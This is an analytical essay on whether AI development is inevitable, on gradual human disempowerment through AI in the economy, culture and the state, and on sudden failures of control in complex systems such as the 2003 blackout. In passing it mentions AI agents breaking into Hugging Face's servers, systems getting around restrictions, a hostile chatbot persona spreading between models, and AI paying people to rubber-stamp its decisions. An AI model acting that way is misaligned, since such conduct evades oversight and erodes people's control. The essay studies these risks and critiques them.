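Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, has published the boldest recent statement of the view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which will eventually reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

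Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for almost identical telephone designs on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also compare whole civilisations. The society Hernán Cortés found in Mexico in 1519 had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigated farms, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and a standing army. They see the same process in AI. They estimate that the computing power for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

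They argue that machines that replace people will outcompete machines that help people do their jobs. A better vacuum helps a cleaner, but each room still needs a cleaner. A robot that works without a cleaner can be copied a thousand times to clean a thousand rooms at once. In their view, any country that refused this kind of growth would fall far behind the others, which makes this a case of Dafoe's mechanism with very large payoffs.

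Mustafa Suleyman is less fatalistic in *The Coming Wave*. He thinks that useful technologies have nearly always spread despite attempts to contain them, but that people must find a way to contain AI. Lovely quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Some enthusiasts for faster development, who call themselves effective accelerationists, even argue from the second law of thermodynamics that human-level AI will arrive.

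Hall and Héroult were both looking for a cheap way to make aluminium, and both found one. Simultaneous inventions like theirs are good evidence that if several people look for something within reach, one of them will probably find it. But Barnett and colleagues also need to show that people had to look and that societies had to adopt what they found, and simultaneous invention doesn't show either. Nobody was seriously trying to prevent any of the inventions on the list.

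The comparison with Mexico is weaker than it sounds. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures, but they had no large draught animals and did not build carts. Critical Maas' *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths. It concludes that there are more workable paths than people assume, though not an unlimited number. It also seriously considers whether such cases reveal much about modern technology. Competition was slower to reach isolated societies, so they had more room to differ.

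Barnett and colleagues also admit that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. This matters a great deal for human control, because if people can influence when AI arrives and how fast, they can influence whether they have time to correct what goes wrong. A dam that only delays a flood can still save lives, because people can walk out of a valley that fills over a season rather than in an hour.

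### What the critics say

Winner criticized this kind of talk in *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998). He complained that the economist Lester Thurow had called technological change a "tectonic force" that people must obey, and that others wrote as if inventions poured out of a volcano. He replied that "nothing is historically necessary" in technological change, and that scholars who examine how technologies develop find social, cultural and political choices. American refrigerators, for example, run on electric motors instead of gas because the electric power industry influenced what people bought decades ago.

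The refrigerator example shows that there were two ways to keep milk cold and that an industry helped pick one, but it doesn't show that a rich society might have gone without refrigerators. In most real choices about technology, people seem to have more control over the form a technology takes than over whether it exists.

The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the form AI takes is what matters. In Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025), he describes four choices that companies are already making about AI. They can try to match human intelligence in general or build tools for people. They can automate existing tasks or create new ones for workers. They can make one very large model for everything or smaller ones for particular fields. Countries can race or cooperate. He takes the idea of AI as a tool from J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 that people and computers would think together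 as partners. Acemoglu argues that ideas like Licklider's led to the computer mouse, hypertext and the internet.

General-purpose models have improved greatly since Acemoglu wrote, which weakens his case that specialised ones would serve people better, but his explanation of why companies take the present course doesn't depend on that case. They know how to make money from automation and advertising, they collect much of their data without paying for it, and in the United States the tax system favours spending on machines over wages. Many in the industry also believe that machines ought to surpass people. His remedies include a tax on digital advertising, a market in which companies pay for data, and changes to the tax on labour. These would change the payoffs, as F does in the game, so they don't require companies to become more public-spirited.

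Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, said on a Carnegie Council podcast in 2026 that people have come to treat AI like the weather, checking the forecast and deciding whether to take an umbrella. She calls this completely wrong, because people build AI and so have the option "of not building it", as well as many ways to build it differently. Her point answers the claim that nobody is responsible, but it is a weaker reply to the argument that competition forces countries to build AI. People also build fighter jets, and a country that would rather not build them may still feel that it has to.

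Two replies to Mechanize address the difficulty more directly. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that determinism treats humanity's current lack of coordination as permanent. People have learned to act together on a larger scale over the centuries, and a civilisation that could act deliberately could choose among technologies, though he concedes that humanity can't do so now. The Cosmos Institute argues that people have steered technology before, and it wants AI's equivalent of renewable energy, a powerful technology that leaves people in charge. If that technology were nearly as profitable as replacing people, not replacing them would cost much less.

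Dafoe thinks this second strategy, changing the order of inventions, is important, but he is cautious about it. He says people could have invented the seatbelt before the car and had it ready. But this requires finding two workable paths and predicting which will turn out better. Businesses pay well to learn which paths are workable, so there are probably few overlooked ones, and nobody is very good at predicting which path will turn out better.

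### Technologies that people held back

The best way to test whether technological advance is inevitable is to look at technologies that people could have had but mostly did without. Barnett and colleagues discuss two, human cloning and nuclear power, and explain each in a way that is consistent with their theory.

They call cloning a genuine counterexample but discount it because it has been feasible for only about one human generation, and even a fully developed version would take decades to give anyone an advantage. This reply is fair, since a government that secretly cloned its best scientist would have to wait at least twenty years to find out whether the clone took up science. In the game, racing alone would bring less than 3. Laws and public disgust were enough to hold people back because hardly anyone had much to gain.

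Nuclear power had benefits, but people could get them from other sources. The United States nearly stopped building reactors and went on heating its houses with coal, oil and gas. This did not leave it vulnerable to countries that kept building them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a technology is easy to restrain when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price.

Nuclear restraint has worked better than people who call it a failure suggest. They consider nuclear weapons the real test because there is no substitute for them, and they point out that several countries built them and those with the largest arsenals have kept them. But in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine do, and South Africa built several and dismantled them. Countries that went without had incentives to do so.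 Some had an ally's promise of protection, which made it less dangerous to hold back, and others expected sanctions if they went ahead. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce, so inspectors have something to look for.

Encryption proved harder to control. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition and promoted a chip that let the government listen in. Barnett and colleagues note that this policy collapsed within five years, as the software spread worldwide over the internet. There was no equivalent of a uranium enrichment plant to inspect, and anyone with a copy could make another.

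Like encryption, an AI model with public weights can spread anywhere, and so can a published method. Training the most advanced models is more like enriching uranium, because it needs huge data centres that an inspector could find. The rewards support Mechanize's argument, since no substitute for very capable AI is in sight and its owner could benefit within months. This makes restraint much harder than it was with cloning, but the small number of builders and the size of their data centres make it easier than it was with encryption.

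Most people, and any company acting alone, therefore have no choice about the advance of AI, but the few governments and companies that matter most do if they can agree and check on one another. The Japanese shoguns had no way to make an agreement that bound the American navy, but the United States and China, which have the leading AI laboratories, have a telephone line and decades of experience with arms control.

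### Whether the prediction makes itself true

Winner's best argument in 1998 was against talking as if technology cannot be stopped. If everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, he argued, it probably will be. He called this the "law of self-fulfilling prophecy". The sociologist Robert K. Merton had coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" half a century earlier. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

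The game shows when this could happen with AI. If there is no penalty for racing, each country races whatever it expects of the other, so talk of inevitability makes no difference. But if the expected penalty F is 1.5, a country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + 0.5 from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one half. If talk of inevitability lowers its estimate of *p* from 60 percent to 40, it will race. Such talk is therefore most dangerous when an agreement is possible but could easily fail.

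Companies may also find talk of inevitability convenient. Kevin Maloney, who interviewed Dignum for the Carnegie Council, suggested that it gives moral cover to a business decision. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to help accelerate the inevitable. An argument can be self-serving and still be right, but people who really thought their own contribution made no difference would have little reason to recruit.

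Leach looked for this kind of talk in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses kept raising and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that American companies are building it for American values, and that it is inevitable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush.

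Leach draws on an older case, described by Winner, in which researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When an organisation representing farm workers sued the university over its use of public money, many people dismissed the critics as opponents of progress, so their complaint never got proper consideration. Leach thinks talk of inevitability does something similar for AI, by making some kinds of law look pointless before anyone has considered them.

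The study shows that senators and industry witnesses talked about AI in similar ways. It doesn't show that the senators picked up this language from the witnesses, since "genie" and "gold rush" were common in newspapers at the time. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each idea came up. The industry figures are also confusing, because Leach describes ten of sixteen participants as coming from industry, but 21 people testified. The senators heard other views too, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers who had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. Blumenthal's forecast turned out to be correct, but we can't tell from the transcripts whether he read the situation well or helped bring about what he predicted.

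Leach also finds a contradiction in industry witnesses calling AI unstoppable while warning that strict rules would hold it back. This is only partly a contradiction, because someone can consistently believe that AI will arrive somewhere in the world and that strict American rules would make it arrive in China first. But that is a claim about competition between two countries, which an agreement could address, whereas comparing AI to a genie implies that there is nothing to negotiate.

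Words for disasters hide decisions more directly. Corpus linguists, who use computers to search millions of words of text, have found that British newspapers often describe refugees as flooding or pouring into the country. Such sentences present people as a mass of water and leave out the war they fled or the minister who set the rules. Musk's tsunami likewise wipes out desk jobs, although in practice an employer has to buy the software and dismiss the staff. These studies are good evidence of how journalists write, but they don't test readers, so they can't show that anyone who reads about a flood of refugees, or a tsunami of AI, forgets that somebody made a decision.

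That requires experiments, and the closest ones come from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people tend to see AI as much more independent of humans than it is. Of the project's 8,255 participants in the United States, 7,867 adults took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers showed each person one short message, or none, and then asked how far they agreed with various statements.

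Two of the messages described the people behind AI, who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, agreement that AI doesn't need humans was 4.4 and 6.2 percent lower among people who saw these messages than among those who saw none. Only one of these effects met the usual standard of statistical significance. The final experiment tested 14 messages on 3,379 people, about 225 for each message, and measured several kinds of belief. With that many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance.

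In a smaller part of the project, the researchers told people in group discussions and interviews that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious. Participants who had talked about AI as an outside force taking over society began to talk about it as something people could control. Only 36 people joined the discussions and another 100 were interviewed, so this is suggestive evidence about how people talk. The explanation may also have reassured them for a poor reason, since a system doesn't have to be conscious to get around a restriction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers did so whether or not they were conscious.

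None of the messages compared AI to a natural disaster or called it inevitable. The project was mainly about bias, and its published graphs show changes in beliefs about bias and about whether AI needs people. It therefore supports only the conclusion that naming the humans involved makes AI seem a little less autonomous. To test Winner's prophecy, an experiment would have some people read about AI as a tsunami and others read about the companies building it, then measure whether the first group was less willing to support a law or an agreement to slow AI down.

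## How could control over AI be lost gradually?

People could lose control over AI even if they never believed it was unstoppable and no AI system disobeyed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and publishers need writers and readers. If AI fills these roles more cheaply, the people who run institutions will have less reason to care what everyone else wants. This loss would be gradual because people would have time to respond to each replacement.

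### Why institutions serve people at all

People influence an economy or a government deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. They also influence it without trying. A woman in Paris can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. None of them has to care about her. Kulveit and colleagues call the deliberate influence explicit and the other kind implicit. They think the implicit kind may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

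Even a dictator depends on people in this way, since someone has to drive the trains and guard the palace. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them, and the Tsar abdicated within days. But dictators have also starved and murdered people whose work they needed, so being needed gives people only limited protection.

### The economy

In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that this share has hardly changed in over a century, even though machines took over weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. Each of those machines did a narrow task, so people moved to work that machines couldn't do, but AI might be able to do that work too. However, workers' share has fallen in most countries since the 1980s, according to research by the economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman cited in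 *The Human Utility Factor* (2026). Most democracies have survived that fall, so a modest decline is evidently not enough to disempower people.

Employers have several reasons to replace people besides competition. A person takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety rules for people, and few similar rules exist for AI. Young people may stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear, which would leave employers short of skilled workers and give them another reason to buy AI.

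Workers may get no early warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues draw on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh to describe a scenario in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers would have the least reason to object while their wages were rising, which is also when they would have the most power to do so.

People could live comfortably even as they lose control. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while people's share of its income falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. People then have twice as much income as before, but four-fifths of all income goes to AI systems that buy more computers and power stations for their own operations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

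According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), many economists expect AI to create new jobs as it destroys old ones, as the Industrial Revolution did, while many AI researchers expect AI that can do most mental work to replace people quickly. They disagree partly about what AI will be able to do. New jobs for people appear if people still do something better or more cheaply than AI, and the case for gradual disempowerment depends on AI being the better choice in nearly every role. If millions of people could still earn a good living from work that AI did badly, they would keep much of their influence.

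### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as ideas, habits and stories that compete for people, much as species compete for food. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now, ideas have needed living people to pass them on, which limited how harmful they could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could keep an idea going without people.

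Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023, is an early example of a pattern passing from one AI system to another through published text. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney funny or alarming. AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep it from reappearing.

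Speed may be a bigger problem. People took years to learn to ignore spam and to recognise online propaganda. If AI systems can invent new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to resist the old ones, people will respond too slowly even though they are still able to respond.

A culture can flourish and still have little influence. Many Indigenous artists in North America use digital media to reach more people than their grandparents could, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole could end up in this position, with plenty of human art but very little human say over what most people read, watch and believe. People with money could slow this down by paying for human work, but that might not stop it, because culture also shapes what people want to buy.

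### The state

Governments depend on their citizens for money, for soldiers and police, and for the officials and judges who apply the law. This dependence gives citizens influence over the state apart from elections. Police can refuse an order, and an official can interpret a harsh rule leniently. A government with autonomous weapons and AI-run surveillance would need fewer people who might refuse, and it could break up a protest before it grew. If AI drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might also need AI to find out what the laws required of them.

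Suppose a government taxes wages and profits at 30 percent each, and over a generation AI doubles the economy while taking over most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Wages** | 60 | 20 |
| **Profits** | 40 | 180 |
| **Tax from wages** | 18 | 6 |
| **Tax from profits** | 12 | 54 |
| **Total revenue** | 30 | 60 |

The government's revenue has doubled, but the share that comes from wages has fallen from 60 percent to 10. Suppose that it can spend 1 unit on schools, which would raise wages by 10 percent, or 1 unit on a power station for data centres, which would raise profits by 10 percent. Before the change, the schools would have brought in 1.8 in extra tax and the power station 1.2, so both would have paid for themselves and the schools would have been the better investment. Now the schools would bring in 0.6 and the power station 5.4. A finance minister who looked only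 at revenue would take money from schools to build power stations.

Strikes would also put less pressure on the government. Before the change, a month-long general strike would cost it at least 1.5 in lost wage tax, or 5 percent of its annual revenue, and probably much more because most machines would also stop. Afterwards, if the AI systems kept working, the same strike would cost it 0.5, or less than 1 percent of annual revenue.

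Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens (pieces of text) that AI systems process, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment than of misery, because oil money has made many of their citizens comfortable while they have very little political power.

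Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It kept taxing wages and saved most of its oil income in a public fund. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, since they pay less tax than workers but politicians court them because they vote. The comparison isn't exact, because pensioners live in countries that still need workers, and those workers expect to grow old. But both cases suggest that a government can keep serving people it doesn't need for money if strong democratic institutions are in place before the money arrives.

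### How a loss in one place weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can do harm, even though people might hope to use one system to correct another. Governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and journalists expose wrongdoing by both. But for decades the tobacco industry spent its profits on influencing both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could likewise use their money to oppose rules that would slow that replacement.

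Even a correction that works can shift the problem elsewhere. In the example above, households that own no shares kept 42 after tax before the change and keep only 14 afterwards. Suppose that the government then pays them 40 from its new revenue. They now have 54, more than before the change, but about 74 percent of their income comes from a government that no longer relies on their taxes. A law to protect people from AI propaganda has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more power over what people may say and read. Shifting power from officials to voters makes the state more vulnerable to propaganda that persuades voters.

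A society depends on all of these institutions to keep control. People notice trouble through the press and prices, decide what to do in elections and parliaments, and intervene through laws, strikes and purchases. If AI-written news misleads voters, even a working parliament will deal with the wrong problem. Accurate news will also change little if parliament answers to a few companies.

But feedback between the systems could just as well protect people's power as erode it. Most democracies start with voters who have some power, and those voters could protect it by taxing AI companies and paying for independent journalism. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the incentives in all three systems favor replacing people with AI, because companies, governments and individuals each gain something by doing so. Their case therefore depends much more on the strength of these incentives than on the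 feedback between systems.

### When switching off costs too much

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two ways people could become unable to take back what they have delegated to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

In self-reinforcing dependence, using AI creates a need for more AI. A company first uses AI to write emails, then to run projects and finally to manage a supply chain too complicated for any person to follow. Its competitors do the same, so business speeds up until only AI can keep pace. By then, a manager who insists on checking every order makes the orders late.

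In irreversible entanglement, essential services come to rely on AI, and the people who could run them without it lose their skills. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody could switch off without enormous harm. They expect armed forces to become dependent too, because an army without AI would lose to one that had it. People give up authority without planning to, because each step saves time or money.

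People tolerate more harm from an AI system as they become more dependent on it. Suppose a bank would lose $1 million by switching off an AI system in its first year, $30 million in its fifth, and $1 billion in its tenth, when the staff who remember the old procedures have retired. If the bank considers only its own costs, it will switch the system off only when keeping it on would cost more. In the tenth year it will therefore tolerate a thousand times as much harm as in the first, even if the system hasn't changed.

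The power grid also shows that people can depend on a technology without losing control of it. People can't do without the grid, but engineers disconnect parts of it every day for repairs, governments regulate electricity prices, and a city can replace a coal plant with wind turbines without cutting off power. Being unable to shut down a whole system is much less dangerous if people can still direct it and replace it piece by piece. Depending on an AI system that only one company understands, and that no other system can replace, would be far worse than depending on the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues are right to worry about lost skills, because people need those skills to replace parts of a system as well as to shut it down.

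### Would it be enough to align each AI system?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its user wanted. They write that institutions can drift away from human interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

Suppose that ten thousand companies each ask an honest AI adviser whether to replace their accountants. Each adviser correctly answers that replacing them would cut costs, and that one company's refusal would hardly affect how many accountants in the country had jobs. All ten thousand companies replace their accountants. Some may later lose customers because fewer people have money to spend, even though none of the advisers gave bad advice. Rules that examine one AI system at a time also miss such combined effects. *The Human Utility Factor* points out that a system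 could pass every check under the European Union's AI Act and still help to shrink household incomes and the tax base through the total effect on jobs.

Aligned AI would also give people new ways to respond. The accountants' own AI systems could warn them years ahead, help them organise, and negotiate on their behalf. If the advisers on both sides could make binding agreements, the companies might agree to pay into a fund for the people they replaced, which no company would do alone. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They are right that aligning each system isn't enough, but doing so would probably make the rest of the problem easier to solve.

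It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. A company's AI works for the company, and a government's AI works for the officials who control it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that if AI powerful enough to dominate humanity obeyed its users, the few people controlling it would have more power than anyone has ever had. This would be a disaster for everyone else, but some people would still be in control. To show that humanity as a whole would lose control, Kulveit and his co-authors must also show that the AI's owners would lose it.

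The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humans would gradually lose control to AI. In his reply to the paper on gradual disempowerment, which thezvi quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he asks when humans were ever in control, and why a future with cheap, widely copied AI wouldn't have "plenty of human ownership". He also points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, yet societies rarely unite to exploit one person. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite against humans either, and thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely.

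The blog's author answers that the paper never says AI systems would collude. Competition would be enough for people to lose control, because owners who let their AI act alone would beat owners who stopped to approve its decisions. This is a fair account of the paper, but it doesn't fully answer Cowen's point about ownership. An owner who lets an AI system run her company has given up the daily decisions, as most shareholders already have, but she still has control if she can change its instructions or replace it.

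Ownership can become a formality, though. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't set the taxes. The monarchy lost this power partly through delegation to ministers, but also through a civil war in which Parliament beheaded Charles I and a revolution that drove out James II. Powerful people usually notice when they are losing power, and they usually fight to keep it.

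### A future without politics

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that this kind of conflict is missing from both *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He says both include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, and omit feedback in which a loss provokes a response that slows or reverses it. He therefore sees them as versions of technological determinism, because people in them only watch as technology develops.

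People have resisted such changes in the past. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Marx's theory about factory workers became a programme for political movements that changed the societies he had described. Jedlička finds early signs of similar resistance to AI, including hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly about AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly educated, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

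Jedlička expects people to respond to what they believe about AI as much as to what it does. *The Human Utility Factor* reports that employers blamed AI for about 55,000 job losses in 2025, nine times as many as the year before. Some of those employers may have been using AI as an excuse for bad business decisions, but he thinks the political effect depends more on whom the public holds responsible.

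He imagines two blocs forming, "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on the AI industry and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. Personal relationships could add to the division. People attached to AI companions might defend them politically, while people who resent being watched and advised by machines might resist AI more strongly.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The United States, China and the European Union have different laws, labour protections and relations between business and government, and early choices are hard to reverse. He thinks AI's effects are likely to differ by region, with a revolt in one place and a settlement in another.

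Jedlička proposes that society could change abruptly before the technology does. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that life changes in ways no one can predict. He uses the term "social singularity" for a political break that people cause because they expect such an advance. If enough people believed that AI was about to take over, they might stop its development. This would be the reverse of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because the prediction would keep itself from coming true.

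*Gradual Disempowerment* mentions strikes, regulation and protest, and discusses whether institutions could keep one another in check, so it is a little unfair to accuse it of containing only reinforcing feedback. It concludes that these defences would weaken as people became less necessary. It also says that people can still intervene, so it is meant as a warning, which succeeds if people act on it. Jedlička is right, however, that the paper gives little attention to how people would fight back or what would decide whether they won.

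His historical examples don't settle that question. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and the British government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Their descendants did much better in the long run, partly because factories needed workers, so workers could strike and later win the vote. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to take away this kind of power. Jedlička acknowledges that resistance can fail and that societies might not be as lucky with AI as they were with earlier machines. He also allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

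### Forty votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some other counts are slightly higher. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a rule requiring public hearings before large projects are approved.

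The campaigns look much like the resistance Jedlička describes. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, introduced more than half of the measures, and that 77 percent of voters rejected data-centre development. The industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to the campaign group Data Center Resistance, and still lost almost everywhere. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

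These results count against the idea that companies can already turn money into political control. They are also an example of corrective feedback. Companies built data centres, people worried about their electricity bills and water, and voters restricted further building.

The ballot measures restricted data centre construction less than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts only about six places that banned construction outright. One Kansas measure sets a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Many other measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period such as 180 days. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. National Law Review notes that the limits may make existing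 data centres more valuable, because fewer new ones will compete with them. A developer whom one town rejects can still try another town or country.

Voters' reasons also differed from the ones Kulveit and his co-authors would give. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, said in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that Ohioans everywhere worried about electricity bills and the reliability of the grid. People see a higher bill every month and can easily tell what caused it. A small loss of influence over the economy is harder to notice, and if AI makes people richer for a while, they may have nothing to complain about. The votes show that local voting still works and that people will resist harms they can see, but they are weaker evidence that people would resist a loss that came with rising incomes.

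### Remedies

*Gradual Disempowerment* admits that nobody has a convincing plan, but it suggests several places to start. Governments could measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of what people read is written by AI. Some of its authors have since discussed an index of disempowerment. Measurements like these would make the theory easier to test, because they could identify particular losses of control that people had time to respond to but didn't.

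They also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own. They expect such rules mainly to buy time, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more it costs them, and countries without the rule will gain an advantage. thezvi is more pessimistic, because an AI system could pay a person to sign whatever it decided, and an official who didn't understand a decision and would lose her job for delaying it would not provide much oversight.

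Another approach is to make institutions more responsive. Besides AI delegates, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, and laws and official decisions that people can understand without a machine's help. In the longer term, they want research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working in people's interests. They acknowledge in *Gradual Disempowerment* that they lack a convincing picture of what such a society would look like.

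Economists have focused on income. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites a warning by Korinek and Lee Lockwood that wages could fall steeply if machines can do nearly all mental work, unless people share in income that doesn't come from wages. It proposes social automation funds as a remedy. Public ownership of this kind would provide more secure income than government payments if each citizen had a legal right to a share, because a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate property. But people would still depend on courts and officials to enforce that right.

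*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing a new kind of corporation for AI agents, treats the remaining problem as political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This assumes that voters will still have influence after people lose their economic importance, and that assumption is in dispute. Because of this uncertainty, *Position* argues that governments should pass a tax on AI soon, while they still depend on the people who would benefit from it.

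## How do complex technologies go out of control suddenly?

Gradual disempowerment would give people years to respond. A power grid or a stock market can go out of control in minutes, even though neither has goals. Investigators have timed some of these failures to the second, so studying them is a good way to understand sudden loss of control before considering an AI system that might work against people.

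### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that systems are dangerous when they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways its designers didn't foresee and its operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, parts depend on each other so closely that a failure spreads before anyone can step in.

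A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. A university is complex, and cancelling one course can upset timetables in unexpected ways, but the staff have weeks to sort it out. A failing dam can flood a valley quickly, but engineers understand how water presses on concrete and know what to watch. A nuclear plant has both properties, so its operators may have to work out what is going wrong while the problem is already spreading.

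Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought such a system would have one sooner or later, even if rarely. He doubted that better management could prevent them. Operators need freedom to improvise when a system is complex, but they need to follow rehearsed steps under central command when it is tightly coupled, and an organisation can't easily provide for both. Adding safety devices can also increase the risk, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others.

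Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, disagreed with Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which fit that description but rarely have disasters, and attributed their safety to constant training, backups and a habit of deferring to whoever knows most about the problem. Perrow's claim is hard to test because he allowed for long periods without accidents, so a good safety record can't refute it. His claim that some failures can't be stopped once they have begun is easier to check.

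### The blackout of 2003

On August 14, 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across parts of eight American states and Ontario, affecting an estimated 50 million people. The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The company FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron.

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
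| **2:14** | The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room fails |
| **3:05 to 3:41** | Three of its main lines fail after sagging into trees |
| **3:39** | Smaller lines nearby begin to fail |
| **4:05:57** | The Sammis-Star line disconnects, closing the main route for power into northern Ohio from the east |
| **4:08:59** | More main lines in Ohio disconnect |
| **4:10:36** | Lines in Michigan begin to disconnect |
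| **4:10:45** | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
| **4:12** | The region has split into isolated pockets |

The control loop failed first at sensing. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that their alarms had stopped working, so they took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong, even when other companies phoned to report trouble. They had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. Investigators later estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that time would have caused a local blackout but prevented the cascade, which cut off 61,800 megawatts.

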